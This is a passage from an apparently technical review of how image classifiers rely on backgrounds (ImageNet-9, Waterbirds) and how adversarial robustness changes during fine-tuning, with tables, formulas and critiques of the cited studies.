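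| Trained on | ORIGINAL | IN-9L | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | MIXED-NEXT | ONLY-FG | NO-FG | ONLY-BG-B | ONLY-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | 85.95 | 80.38 | 73.80 | 53.58 | 48.77 | 63.23 | 42.22 | 32.94 | 40.54 |
| IN-9L | 96.32 | 94.61 | 89.90 | 75.60 | 71.21 | 84.12 | 55.78 | 34.02 | 43.60 |
| MIXED-SAME | 75.01 | 69.21 | 74.40 | 51.36 | 45.41 | 61.65 | 39.85 | 35.19 | 41.58 |
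| MIXED-RAND | 73.23 | 67.53 | 71.33 | 71.53 | 71.09 | 74.89 | 26.72 | 15.33 | 14.62 |
| MIXED-NEXT | 52.32 | 46.44 | 48.49 | 53.28 | 78.07 | 59.60 | 16.20 | 11.19 | 8.22 |
| ONLY-FG | 54.62 | 51.50 | 47.63 | 35.88 | 33.04 | 84.20 | 27.90 | 23.58 | 22.59 |
| NO-FG | 48.94 | 47.62 | 42.79 | 18.74 | 13.70 | 31.48 | 70.91 | 36.79 | 42.52 |
| ONLY-BG-B | 42.10 | 41.01 | 38.37 | 15.41 | 10.35 | 21.38 | 37.85 | 54.30 | 42.54 |
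| ONLY-BG-T | 49.06 | 47.94 | 45.80 | 17.09 | 11.48 | 19.19 | 40.84 | 38.49 | 50.25 |

The network trained on the original photographs classifies 85.95% of new photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 73.80% when the background is swapped for another from the same class, and to 53.58% when the background is random. Training on ordinary photographs therefore produces nearly as much reliance on backgrounds as training on MIXED-SAME does. The background gap is 20.2 points for the former and 23.0 for the latter.

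The network trained on randomised backgrounds classifies 73.23% of the original photographs correctly, 12.7 points less than the network trained on the original photographs. It scores about 71% on all three mixed versions, and is more accurate than the other network by 18.0 points on randomised backgrounds and 22.3 points on MIXED-NEXT.

Most of those 12.7 points are lost because the training pictures are composites, rather than because their backgrounds are uninformative. The MIXED-SAME network, which had informative backgrounds throughout training, still reaches only 75.01% on the originals. Training on composites therefore accounts for 10.9 of the 12.7 points, and randomising the backgrounds lowers accuracy by only 1.8 points more. Composites have rough edges, and they also break links between object and background that are finer than the class label. For example, a gull in MIXED-SAME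 may stand in a forest, because a forest is a suitable background for the class "bird".

The MIXED-NEXT row shows that a background can help a network classify an object even when the two don't naturally go together, as long as the background predicted the label in training. Every object in this dataset stands on a background from the next class in the list. The network trained on it scores 78.07% on new pictures of this kind, higher than the MIXED-SAME network (74.40%) and the MIXED-RAND network (71.53%) score on new pictures of their own kinds. Its accuracy drops to 48.49% on matching backgrounds, below the 53.28% it gets on random ones, so a matching background misleads this network.

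It is less clear why MIXED-NEXT beats MIXED-SAME. One possibility is that similar animals live in similar places, so in MIXED-SAME, classes with similar-looking objects often have similar-looking backgrounds too. Shifting the backgrounds by one class would break that link.

The MIXED-NEXT network also shows that the background gap, which is accuracy on matching backgrounds minus accuracy on randomised ones, can understate a network's reliance on backgrounds. The network loses 24.8 points when the backgrounds it learned from are randomised, but its gap is −4.8 points, which would suggest that backgrounds have only a small negative effect. The gap measures reliance properly only when the training backgrounds matched the label in the ordinary way.

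Removing the background from training pictures works less well than randomising it, since the network never has to learn to ignore scenery. The ONLY-FG network, trained on objects against black, scores 84.20% on new objects against black but 35.88% on randomised backgrounds, half the MIXED-RAND network's score. It even has a background gap of 11.8 points, probably because some training cut-outs kept scraps of background. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern with a pretrained backbone on Waterbirds. A network fine-tuned on birds against plain grey had a worst-group accuracy of 95.5% on grey and 75.2% on real scenes, while one fine-tuned on scenes that matched the bird only half the time reached 91.9% on real scenes.

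### What pretraining changes

The networks in the table all started from random weights. Xiao and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and these had background gaps of 6 to 14 points, compared with 13 to 22 for networks trained on the nine classes of IN-9L. The two ranges cover different architectures, and in each of them the least accurate network had the largest gap. A ResNet-50 appears in both groups and makes a fairer comparison:

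| ResNet-50 | Original photographs | Matching backgrounds | Randomised backgrounds | Background gap | Background only (tiled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
| Trained on IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

The two networks are equally accurate on photographs and almost equally accurate on randomised backgrounds. The pretrained network has a smaller gap because a matching background helps it less, and it can seldom predict the class correctly from the background alone. Its gap is also smaller on the log-odds scale, at 0.37 compared with 1.06 for the other network.

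Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that finer classes force a network to look at the object, because a background that separates dogs from fish does not separate two breeds of dog. They trained networks on 144 ImageNet classes, 16 from each of the nine broad classes, then merged the classes in steps until nine were left, keeping the photographs the same. The gap was 13.3 points with 144 classes and 2.3 points larger with nine. Finer classes therefore reduced the gap slightly, but they also lowered accuracy on the original images. However, the test was much less fine-grained than ImageNet itself, which has 116 classes of dog alone.

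The second explanation was the amount of data. As the training set grew from a quarter of the size of ImageNet-9 to four times its size, accuracy rose on every test set while the gap stayed about the same. In the large table, the gap is 20.2 points for the network trained on the original photographs and 14.3 for the one trained on IN-9L, but the second network is much more accurate overall. In log-odds its gap is slightly larger, 1.06 compared with 0.89, so the extra photographs do not seem to have made it less dependent on backgrounds.

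The cause is therefore still uncertain. Xiao and colleagues suggest that photographs from the hundreds of other ImageNet classes might matter, or that the nine classes need even more data than ImageNet has. The label set may also matter, because a network with 1,000 labels can predict a class outside the nine when a scene is misleading or empty, while a network with only nine labels cannot.

Better pretrained networks still use backgrounds. Across the architectures that Xiao and colleagues tested, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were also more accurate on background-only pictures. They had a smaller accuracy gap between mixed images with matching backgrounds and those with misleading ones, because accuracy on the misleading ones rose faster.

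### Retraining the last layer

Since a network can recognise the object and still give the background too much weight, Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer, a method they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train or fine-tune a network in the ordinary way, on data where the background may predict the label.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a smaller set of pictures in which the background does not predict the label.
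4. Run these pictures through the frozen network and record the features.
5. Fit a new last layer to those features by logistic regression.

On ImageNet-9 the frozen network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the reweighting pictures came from MIXED-RAND. For comparison, they also fitted a last layer on the 45,000 original training photographs. That baseline reached 92% on objects against black and 86% on randomised backgrounds, so the features for recognising the object were there before any retraining. (The 86% is itself well above the 76.3% that Xiao and colleagues measured for a pretrained ResNet-50 with its 1,000-class last layer, which fits the idea that the number of possible answers matters.)

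Retraining the last layer on MIXED-RAND pictures improved accuracy on randomised backgrounds, on black backgrounds and on objects pasted over paintings, even though painted backgrounds were absent from the retraining pictures. When the retraining set combined randomised pictures with originals, accuracy on the original photographs fell only slightly. Some fall is expected, because the backgrounds in those photographs help to identify the objects. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings, the gain was small even with all 45,000 pictures, because the difficulty there lies mostly in the style of the objects.

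A further observation explains why changing one layer can do so much. On Waterbirds, the score a fine-tuned network gives each label is close to a sum of two parts:

$$z(\text{bird on background}) \approx z(\text{bird}) + z(\text{background})$$

For a waterbird in a forest, the first term pushes the prediction towards "waterbird", the second pushes it towards "landbird", and the larger term determines the result. Retraining shrinks the second term. On the standard Waterbirds data, with a group-balanced part of the validation set used for step 3, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

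Networks can also rely too much on spurious features in the foreground. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that networks had to classify the scene and the bird was the spurious feature, the networks relied too much on the bird.

Frozen features do not always contain enough information to identify the object. In another experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and an object that was harder to classify in its bottom half, which determined the label. When both halves indicated the same label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could classify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on it alone. When they did so in every picture and the bottom half was a car or a truck, it could not. These networks had no pretraining. On Waterbirds, a backbone pretrained on ImageNet retained the bird features even when the correlation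 was perfect. This may not hold for objects unlike anything in the pretraining data.

### Class balance and model size

Balancing the classes requires only the labels, whereas last-layer retraining requires knowing which pictures have unusual backgrounds. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared methods of balancing the classes when fine-tuning ConvNeXt-V2, a more modern image network pretrained on ImageNet.

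The simplest way to balance the classes is to throw away landbirds at random until the classes are equal. On Waterbirds this lowered worst-group accuracy because it also cut the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and the network learns from those pictures that water does not mean "waterbird". Keeping every picture and drawing waterbirds more often gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.9%. However, this repeats the 56 waterbirds on land many times, and on two other, more unbalanced datasets the repetition led to severe overfitting late in training.

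LaBonte and colleagues' own method is a compromise. They discard landbirds only until there are two for each waterbird, which leaves about 111 landbirds over water, and then draw the waterbirds twice as often. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, a small improvement over plain oversampling. As expected, all of these figures are well below what last-layer retraining achieves, because balancing the classes leaves about 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background, so the background still predicts the class very well.

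Class balancing also affects how accuracy changes with model size. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether larger networks do better or worse on rare groups. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned networks of 3.4 million to 101 million weights and found that worst-group accuracy generally rose with size if the classes were suitably balanced. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, the trend was flat or downward. On Waterbirds, accuracy kept improving well past the size at which the network labels every training picture correctly. Repeating an older ResNet study with balanced classes also improved the trend on Waterbirds, for both linear probes and full fine-tuning. A finding that larger models rely more on backgrounds may therefore reflect the class proportions as much as the models.

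### Whitening the features

Even on frozen features, training a linear probe introduces its own bias toward features with larger values. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) attributes this bias to the usual penalty on large weights. Suppose the background feature takes the values 5 and −5 for the two classes and the bird feature takes 1 and −1. To produce a score of at least 1 in the right direction, the probe needs a weight of 0.2 on the background or a weight of 1 on the bird. The penalty is the squared weight, so it is 0.04 for the background and 1 for the bird. The probe therefore relies on the background and fits the few exceptions some other way, for instance by memorising them using irrelevant features.

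Whitening removes this advantage. It subtracts the average from each feature, rotates the features into uncorrelated directions, and divides each direction by its standard deviation. In the rotated and rescaled coordinates, an ordinary probe minimises its classification loss plus

$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where v_k is the weight on direction k, λ_k is the variance of the original features in that direction, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Directions with a large variance are cheap. Fitting the probe to whitened features replaces every λ_k with 1, so all directions cost the same. In practice the smallest variances are unreliable estimates, and dividing by them would blow up noise, so Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate.

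A class-balanced probe was fitted to features from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without background labels or a balanced validation set. Rescaling each feature separately, a more common step, did 23.6 points worse than whitening because it leaves the correlations between features in place. Whitening also improved last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, and results with a vision transformer were similar.

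Whitening assumes that the spurious feature has large variance, which may not be true. On a text benchmark where the spurious feature is a negation word, whitening made no significant difference.

It also assumes that some training pictures break the pattern. Holstege and colleagues work out what a whitened probe learns in an idealised dataset with one core feature, one spurious feature and a great deal of noise. From their formulas, the influence of the spurious feature on the score, relative to that of the core feature, is

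$$\frac{\rho \sigma^2}{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \rho = 2\alpha - 1$$

where α is the share of training pictures in which the two features agree and σ is the spread of each feature within a class. The scale of the spurious feature has dropped out, which is the purpose of whitening. With σ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.045 at α = 0.95 and 0.20 at α = 0.99. As α approaches 1, so does the ratio. The theorem itself requires α below 1, but the limit makes sense: if two features always agree and are equally reliable, nothing in the data tells the probe which of them to prefer. Holstege and colleagues did not test whitening on a version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, and this calculation gives little reason to expect that it would be enough there.

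### When every training background matches its label

Several methods that look strong on standard Waterbirds depend on the 240 training images whose background doesn't match the bird. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* repeats the benchmark without those images. Worst-group accuracy for last-layer retraining then falls from 90.7% to 15.1%, below the 33.4% of ordinary fine-tuning. A method that puts extra weight on the worst group during training falls from 82.2% to 27.6%. The backbone probably still contains the bird features, since Kirichenko and colleagues reached 94% on grey backgrounds after the same kind of training, but the last layer has no images from which it could learn to use them.

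AutoBackSwap, the paper's own method, trains the classifier on birds pasted over backgrounds drawn from both classes, with random changes to each bird's size, position and angle. To make these images, people mark which patches contain the bird in 287 training images, about 5% of the training set, and a small network learns to do the same for the rest. A second network fills in the background where each bird was removed. The method needs no background labels. Worst-group accuracy was 92.2% when every bird in the original training data appeared on its class's usual background.

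Filling the hole left by the bird with the picture's average colour, instead of a realistic background, lowered accuracy by only about two points. Marking too little of the bird hurt accuracy badly, presumably because the rest stays in the "background" and gets pasted into other pictures with it, while marking too much did little harm. On a new set of vehicle images in which the background is almost completely misleading, AutoBackSwap had a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. But on the easiest setting of Spawrious, a set of artificial pictures of dogs, it scored slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning, at 88.9% compared with 89.1%.

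Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, change the backbone before fine-tuning begins. They work with CLIP and SigLIP 2, networks pretrained to match images with captions. In these networks the features of a scene come close to the sum of the features of the object and those of the background. Averaging the features of one object over many random backgrounds should therefore cancel whatever is particular to each background. Their method, background-invariant pretraining, has two stages:

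1. Paste each object onto many random backgrounds, run the results through a frozen copy of the backbone, and average the features. The average is the object's anchor.
2. Train the backbone so that the same object, on any new random background, produces features that point in the direction of its anchor.

After that, the backbone stays fixed and a linear probe is trained on the task as usual. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for methods with results at both correlation levels. The ResNet50 rows come from the background-swapping paper and the others from Zaazou and Thomas.

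| Backbone | Method | 95% of training backgrounds match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| ResNet50 | Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| ResNet50 | AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 92.2% |
| CLIP | Linear probe | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP | Probing, then full fine-tuning | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| CLIP | Linear probe after background-invariant pretraining | 92.1% | 91.8% |
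| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Probing, then full fine-tuning | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe after background-invariant pretraining | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Larger and more varied pretraining has not solved the problem by itself. When background and class are perfectly correlated, probes on CLIP and SigLIP 2 do worse than a fine-tuned ResNet50.

The Waterbirds results for background-invariant pretraining need careful interpretation, because Zaazou and Thomas made their pretraining composites by placing birds on random backgrounds, with both taken from the same two collections that Waterbirds uses. Even when the probe's training data has no birds on unusual backgrounds, the backbone has already been trained on many similar examples. To measure the effect of this exposure, they trained a control on the same composites with ordinary labels. With a perfect correlation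 between bird type and background, the control reached 71.4% for CLIP and 76.8% for SigLIP 2, so the composites account for most of the improvement and the anchors for the remaining 16 to 20 points.

Tests on real photographs are more convincing in this respect. On pairs of bird species photographed in common and uncommon surroundings, worst-group accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with the untouched backbone. The gain for telling cars from trucks was 30 points, even though Zaazou and Thomas had left trucks out of the objects used for the anchors. The anchors seem to be necessary for such transfer. When they replaced the anchors with two arbitrary directions, one per class, worst-group accuracy stayed at 90.2% on composites but fell to 11.7% on a real-world test.

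Both methods that still work when backgrounds perfectly correlate with labels use information about which pixels belong to the object, which the labels do not contain. A small amount of this information can be enough. Zaazou and Thomas got within 3 points of their full result with 50 cut-out objects, and bounding boxes instead of outlines still gave 82.5%. Last-layer retraining, class balancing and whitening lack this information and can only reweight existing examples or features.

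### What ignoring the background costs

In ordinary photographs the background often helps identify the object, so removing it should lower clean accuracy in some cases. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, tested this by cropping. A general-purpose detector proposes boxes that may contain an object, and the classifier receives only the contents of a box. On a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, this raised a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 92.1%. On Spawrious, fine-tuning on crops raised a small ConvNeXt's overall accuracy from 37.9% to 94.3%.

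On ImageNet, cropping lowered a ConvNeXt's accuracy only from 82.4% to 82.2%, but it lowered SigLIP 2's from 82.1% to 77.2%. On a subset of ImageNet where objects and backgrounds are especially strongly correlated, SigLIP 2 lost 17.1 points. Losing the background explains only part of these drops, because the detector sometimes crops to the wrong object, while the full image still contains the right one.

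Janouskova and colleagues therefore combine the two views. The classifier makes one prediction from the best crop and one from the full picture. They score each prediction by multiplying the classifier's confidence by the detector's confidence that the box contains an object, and keep the prediction with the higher score. For the full picture, they use the detector's confidence in its most prominent box. On ImageNet, the combination was slightly more accurate than the full picture alone for both networks. On Spawrious, it scored 83.0%, well above the full picture alone but 11 points below the crop alone, because one of the two views still includes the misleading background.

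The background can help identify fungi, since many species grow only in particular surroundings. Fine-tuning and testing on crops lowered a ConvNeXt's accuracy on fungus species from 47.6% to 45.0%, and combining the crop with the full image raised it to 48.2%.

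## How much adversarial robustness survives fine-tuning?

A fine-tuned classifier's accuracy under attack depends mainly on whether its backbone was robust before fine-tuning and how much fine-tuning changed it. Most public backbones were pretrained without adversarial examples, so classifiers built on them usually fail almost completely under attack unless the fine-tuning itself is adversarial.

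### Ordinary backbones and the floor at zero

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) trained a new last layer for CIFAR-10 on each of two ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They attacked both classifiers with 20 steps of PGD and an l-infinity budget of 5 brightness levels. The classifier with the ordinary backbone was 90.49% accurate on clean images and 0.01% accurate under attack, compared with 88.33% and 22.66% for the one with the adversarially trained backbone.

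The formula for a linear probe helps to explain the difference. If the attacker changes the picture x by δ, the score changes by at most

$$|v^{\top} g_B(x+\delta) - v^{\top} g_B(x)| \le \|v\|_2 \, \|g_B(x+\delta) - g_B(x)\|_2$$

The second factor on the right is how far the attack moves the features. Ordinary pretraining does not limit this distance, and a linear probe cannot reduce it because the probe changes only v. Adversarial pretraining limits it, at least on the pretraining images.

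An accuracy of 0.01% on the CIFAR-10 test set means that one picture in 10,000 is classified correctly. If two classifiers, one fine-tuned on matching backgrounds and one on randomised backgrounds, both scored 0.01% under attack, the two-model gap would be zero however much either of them used the background. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with Places365, a scene dataset of about 1.8 million images. Their models reached about 50% clean accuracy and 5% under attack, too low to draw conclusions about robustness.

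Experimenters can avoid the floor by shrinking the budget or by starting from an adversarially trained backbone, as Moayeri and colleagues did in their background experiments. Using such a backbone doesn't necessarily reduce clean accuracy. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained backbones often gave better clean accuracy on new tasks than ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

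### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack throughout fine-tuning, not just at the end. They fine-tuned 231 models from an ordinary ViT-Base, a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images, using seven methods and six datasets. They used five of the datasets to test robustness to attacks and one to test robustness to natural shifts. They attacked the models every 50 updates at first and less often later, about 2,100 times in all, with the budget of 1/255 described in the first section.

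On Caltech256, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 updates. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. It rose and fell this way with every method, always peaking within the first three passes through the data. Li and colleagues suggest that the new weights first learn to use the pretrained features, which raises both accuracies, and the model then picks up patterns that predict the label but fail under small changes to the image. They did not measure which features the models used, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a model learns each one.

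To compare methods, they plotted every saved version of a model by its two accuracies, dropped any version that another version beat on both, and measured the area under the curve through the remaining points. A model with perfect accuracy on both would score 1.

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Only the constants added in each layer | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
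| Adapter | Small new layers between the old ones | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | Compact additions to the attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Compacter | Adapter layers in compressed form | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA3 | Factors that rescale internal values | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | Only the last layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
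| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit's area was 81.5% above the average of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter led on the other three, by 24% on Caltech256, 34.6% on CUB200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. (The paper's text attaches some of these percentages to the wrong datasets. Those given here follow from the areas.)

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks, and that complex tasks call for changes in or around the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different parts of the picture. The table only weakly supports this. BitFit's area is within 0.01 of Compacter's on all three complex tasks. Adapter changes the model in the same places as Compacter, but has the lowest area on two of those tasks. Full fine-tuning is below average on every dataset but never last. Linear probing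 has the lowest area on three datasets, perhaps because an ordinary backbone has little robustness for it to preserve.

The task affected the results as much as the method did. Every method had a larger area on Caltech256 (256 classes) than on CIFAR-10 (ten classes). However, the trade-off was gentler on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack stayed fairly stable over the last 2 points of clean accuracy. On Caltech256, CUB200 and Stanford Dogs, accuracy under attack dropped sharply over the last 10 points. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to how finely the model must distinguish the classes, since telling 200 bird species apart depends on small details that an attacker can easily disturb.

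They also offer a mathematical argument for why updating more weights should hurt. In their toy model, a picture has d weak features, each with a mean of η or −η depending on the label and a variance of 1. The pretrained classifier weights them equally, and fine-tuning doubles k of the weights. They derive that 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

so that updating more weights lets the model succeed with weaker, more fragile features. The derivation contains an error, because it treats the old and new contributions of a feature as independent when they come from the same number. If k = d, every weight doubles and no answer changes, so the requirement cannot change either. The correct bound is 2.33√(d + 3k)/(d + k), which is 2.33/√d both without fine-tuning and with full fine-tuning. The experiments do not depend on this argument.

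### Natural shifts

Li and colleagues did not find the same rise and fall under natural shifts. They fine-tuned on one of the six styles in DomainNet, such as clip art, sketches or real photographs, and tested on the other five. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary accuracy, then levelled off. Both declined slightly late in training, probably because of overfitting.

Peak accuracy on unfamiliar styles was highest with full fine-tuning (about 73%) and lowest with linear probing (about 61%). Kumar and colleagues found the opposite order on their datasets, so neither method is reliably better under natural shifts. The result shows that the two kinds of robustness can diverge during fine-tuning. It doesn't show how either responds to a swapped background, because DomainNet changes the style of the whole picture, including the object.

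### Keeping the robustness of the backbone

Ordinary fine-tuning can preserve some of an adversarially trained backbone's robustness, especially if it leaves most layers unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues took adversarially trained networks with 17 blocks of layers, reset the last few blocks and retrained them on unaltered images. Retraining only the final blocks did not reduce accuracy under attack, but accuracy dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

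*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared six fine-tuning methods on adversarially trained transformers. With ordinary fine-tuning on Caltech256, linear probing kept at least 20% more accuracy under attack than any other method, at similar clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, linear probing had no clear advantage and lower clean accuracy, probably because the frozen features suited the task less well.

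Fine-tuning can reduce robustness even when the backbone is frozen. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022), retraining only the last layer on unaltered images raised clean accuracy but reduced accuracy under attack by a larger amount. This is consistent with the inequality above, because the new layer may have larger weights or rely on the combinations of features that an attack changes most.

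### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning can add robustness, but only if it can update the right layers. On ordinary backbones, Hua and colleagues' adversarial linear probes stayed below 5% accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Full fine-tuning did best on these backbones because it could change the features. Pretraining on a larger dataset, as in CLIP, was no substitute for adversarial pretraining.

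Even full adversarial fine-tuning can fail when the pretrained model is not robust. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found that training against attacks from the first update delays learning of the new task. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy began to rise around pass 10 of 50 through the training data on Caltech256, but only after pass 30 on Aircraft, a dataset of similar-looking aeroplane models. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

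Their remedy is to fine-tune without attacks for 12 passes, then raise the attack budget steadily to its target by pass 37 and keep it there. The table shows the results on Aircraft for Swin, another transformer, under a ten-step attack at 4/255.

| Backbone | Budget during fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary | Raised gradually | 73.8% | 32.0% |
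| Adversarially trained | Fixed | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| Adversarially trained | Raised gradually | 77.2% | 49.9% |

The schedule restored the ordinary backbone's clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack remained well below that of the adversarially trained backbone. On the adversarially trained backbone, the schedule raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness somewhat.

Linear probing and full fine-tuning also work well in sequence. Hua and colleagues first trained the last layer adversarially on an adversarially trained Swin, then continued with the whole network. Averaged over five datasets, with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

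| Adversarial fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.0% | 37.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.3% | 40.0% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 84.0% | 46.3% |

The two single-stage methods differ in how much of their robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning. On Caltech256, this fine-tuning accounted for 13% of the linear probe's final robustness and 99% of the fully fine-tuned network's. The rest of the probe's robustness came from the backbone.

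A backbone that was not adversarially trained may not be a handicap if fine-tuning is long enough. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 adversarial fine-tuning runs, covering 40 backbones and six datasets, with settings tuned separately for each. The best result came from one of these ordinary backbones, a ConvNeXt, after 50 passes of full fine-tuning. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over clean images, attacks in three norms and common corruptions such as blur, compared with about 43% for the best linear probe. Adversarially trained backbones took the top three places when fine-tuning was limited to five passes or to the last layer, but ranked no higher than ninth in the long runs.

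### What an attacked accuracy needs beside it

The same classifier can look robust or helpless depending on the test, so an accuracy under attack is readable only if a study also reports:

- The backbone's pretraining, including any attacks used in it, and the layers that fine-tuning updated.
- Whether fine-tuning was itself adversarial, with which norm and budget, and when it stopped. On Caltech256, Li and colleagues would have reported about 25% instead of 10% had they stopped at update 400.
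- The norm and budget of the test attack. On Stanford Dogs, Hua and colleagues' linear probe beat the Adapter method by 73.5% to 68.5% at 4/255 and lost by 30.9% to 36.3% at 8/255. The backbone's own adversarial training had used 4/255. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest also reporting the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target.
- The type of attack, its number of steps and its step size.
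- Clean accuracy, since a classifier that has not learned the task will also fail under attack.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the type and length of attack. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a last layer on an ordinary transformer to tell aeroplanes from cars. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy was 32.8% after ten steps of PGD, 19.1% after twenty and 2.1% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of different attacks. But for a defence that they tested on CIFAR-10, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (66.1%) than under twenty steps of PGD (40.3%), so the figure to use is the lowest that any attack gives.

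Studies should also report what the attacker knows. The attacks described so far assume full access to the finished classifier. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge, using 352 models built on 21 public backbones. Attackers who knew only the backbone often did nearly as well as those with full access. Models that differed from the backbone only in their last layers were the most vulnerable, so keeping the fine-tuned classifier secret does little to protect them.

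In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned ResNet50, DenseNet and MobileNet on four datasets and attacked them with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. They report only the lowest and highest accuracy for each attack, and they do not give the norm or the number of steps. ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.4% on clean pictures and between 23.2% and 49.4% under PGD. If the budget is an l-infinity bound on pixel values from 0 to 1, 0.5 is enough to turn every picture grey and leave any classifier with 10% accuracy, so an attack that leaves 23.2% is far from the strongest possible. For MobileNet on handwritten digits, the lowest accuracy was 69.6% under PGD and 10.2% under the one-step attack, although PGD should normally be the stronger of the two. We therefore cannot tell from these figures which of the three networks is most robust.

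## Does fine-tuning on matching backgrounds raise accuracy under attack?

In the one direct test, classifiers fine-tuned and tested on matching backgrounds were more accurate under attack than classifiers fine-tuned and tested on randomised ones. Moayeri and colleagues call this the "reverse effect". Their main finding is that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, and here a spurious feature increases resistance to attacks. Both the fine-tuning images and the test images differed between the two groups, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

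### The ImageNet-9 experiment

The backbones came from a suite of twenty ResNet18s and ResNet50s that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Ten were trained against l2 attacks, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and ten against l-infinity attacks, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. For each backbone, Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on images with matching backgrounds and another on images with randomised ones. They tested each copy on images with the same kind of background it was fine-tuned on, first unaltered and then attacked with the norm and budget from the backbone's pretraining.

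Each backbone therefore has two two-model gaps, one on unaltered pictures and one under attack. With A_ε for accuracy under an attack with budget ε, and the other symbols as before, the gap under attack is

$$\mathrm{TM}_\varepsilon = A_\varepsilon(f_S, S) - A_\varepsilon(f_R, R)$$

and setting ε to zero gives the clean gap. Both gaps were positive for every backbone, and the gap under attack was larger than the clean gap in nearly all cases. Moayeri and colleagues plot these gaps but don't list their values, and their text doesn't name the exceptions.

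They chose adversarially trained backbones because accuracy under attack is more informative for networks that have already met attacks in training.

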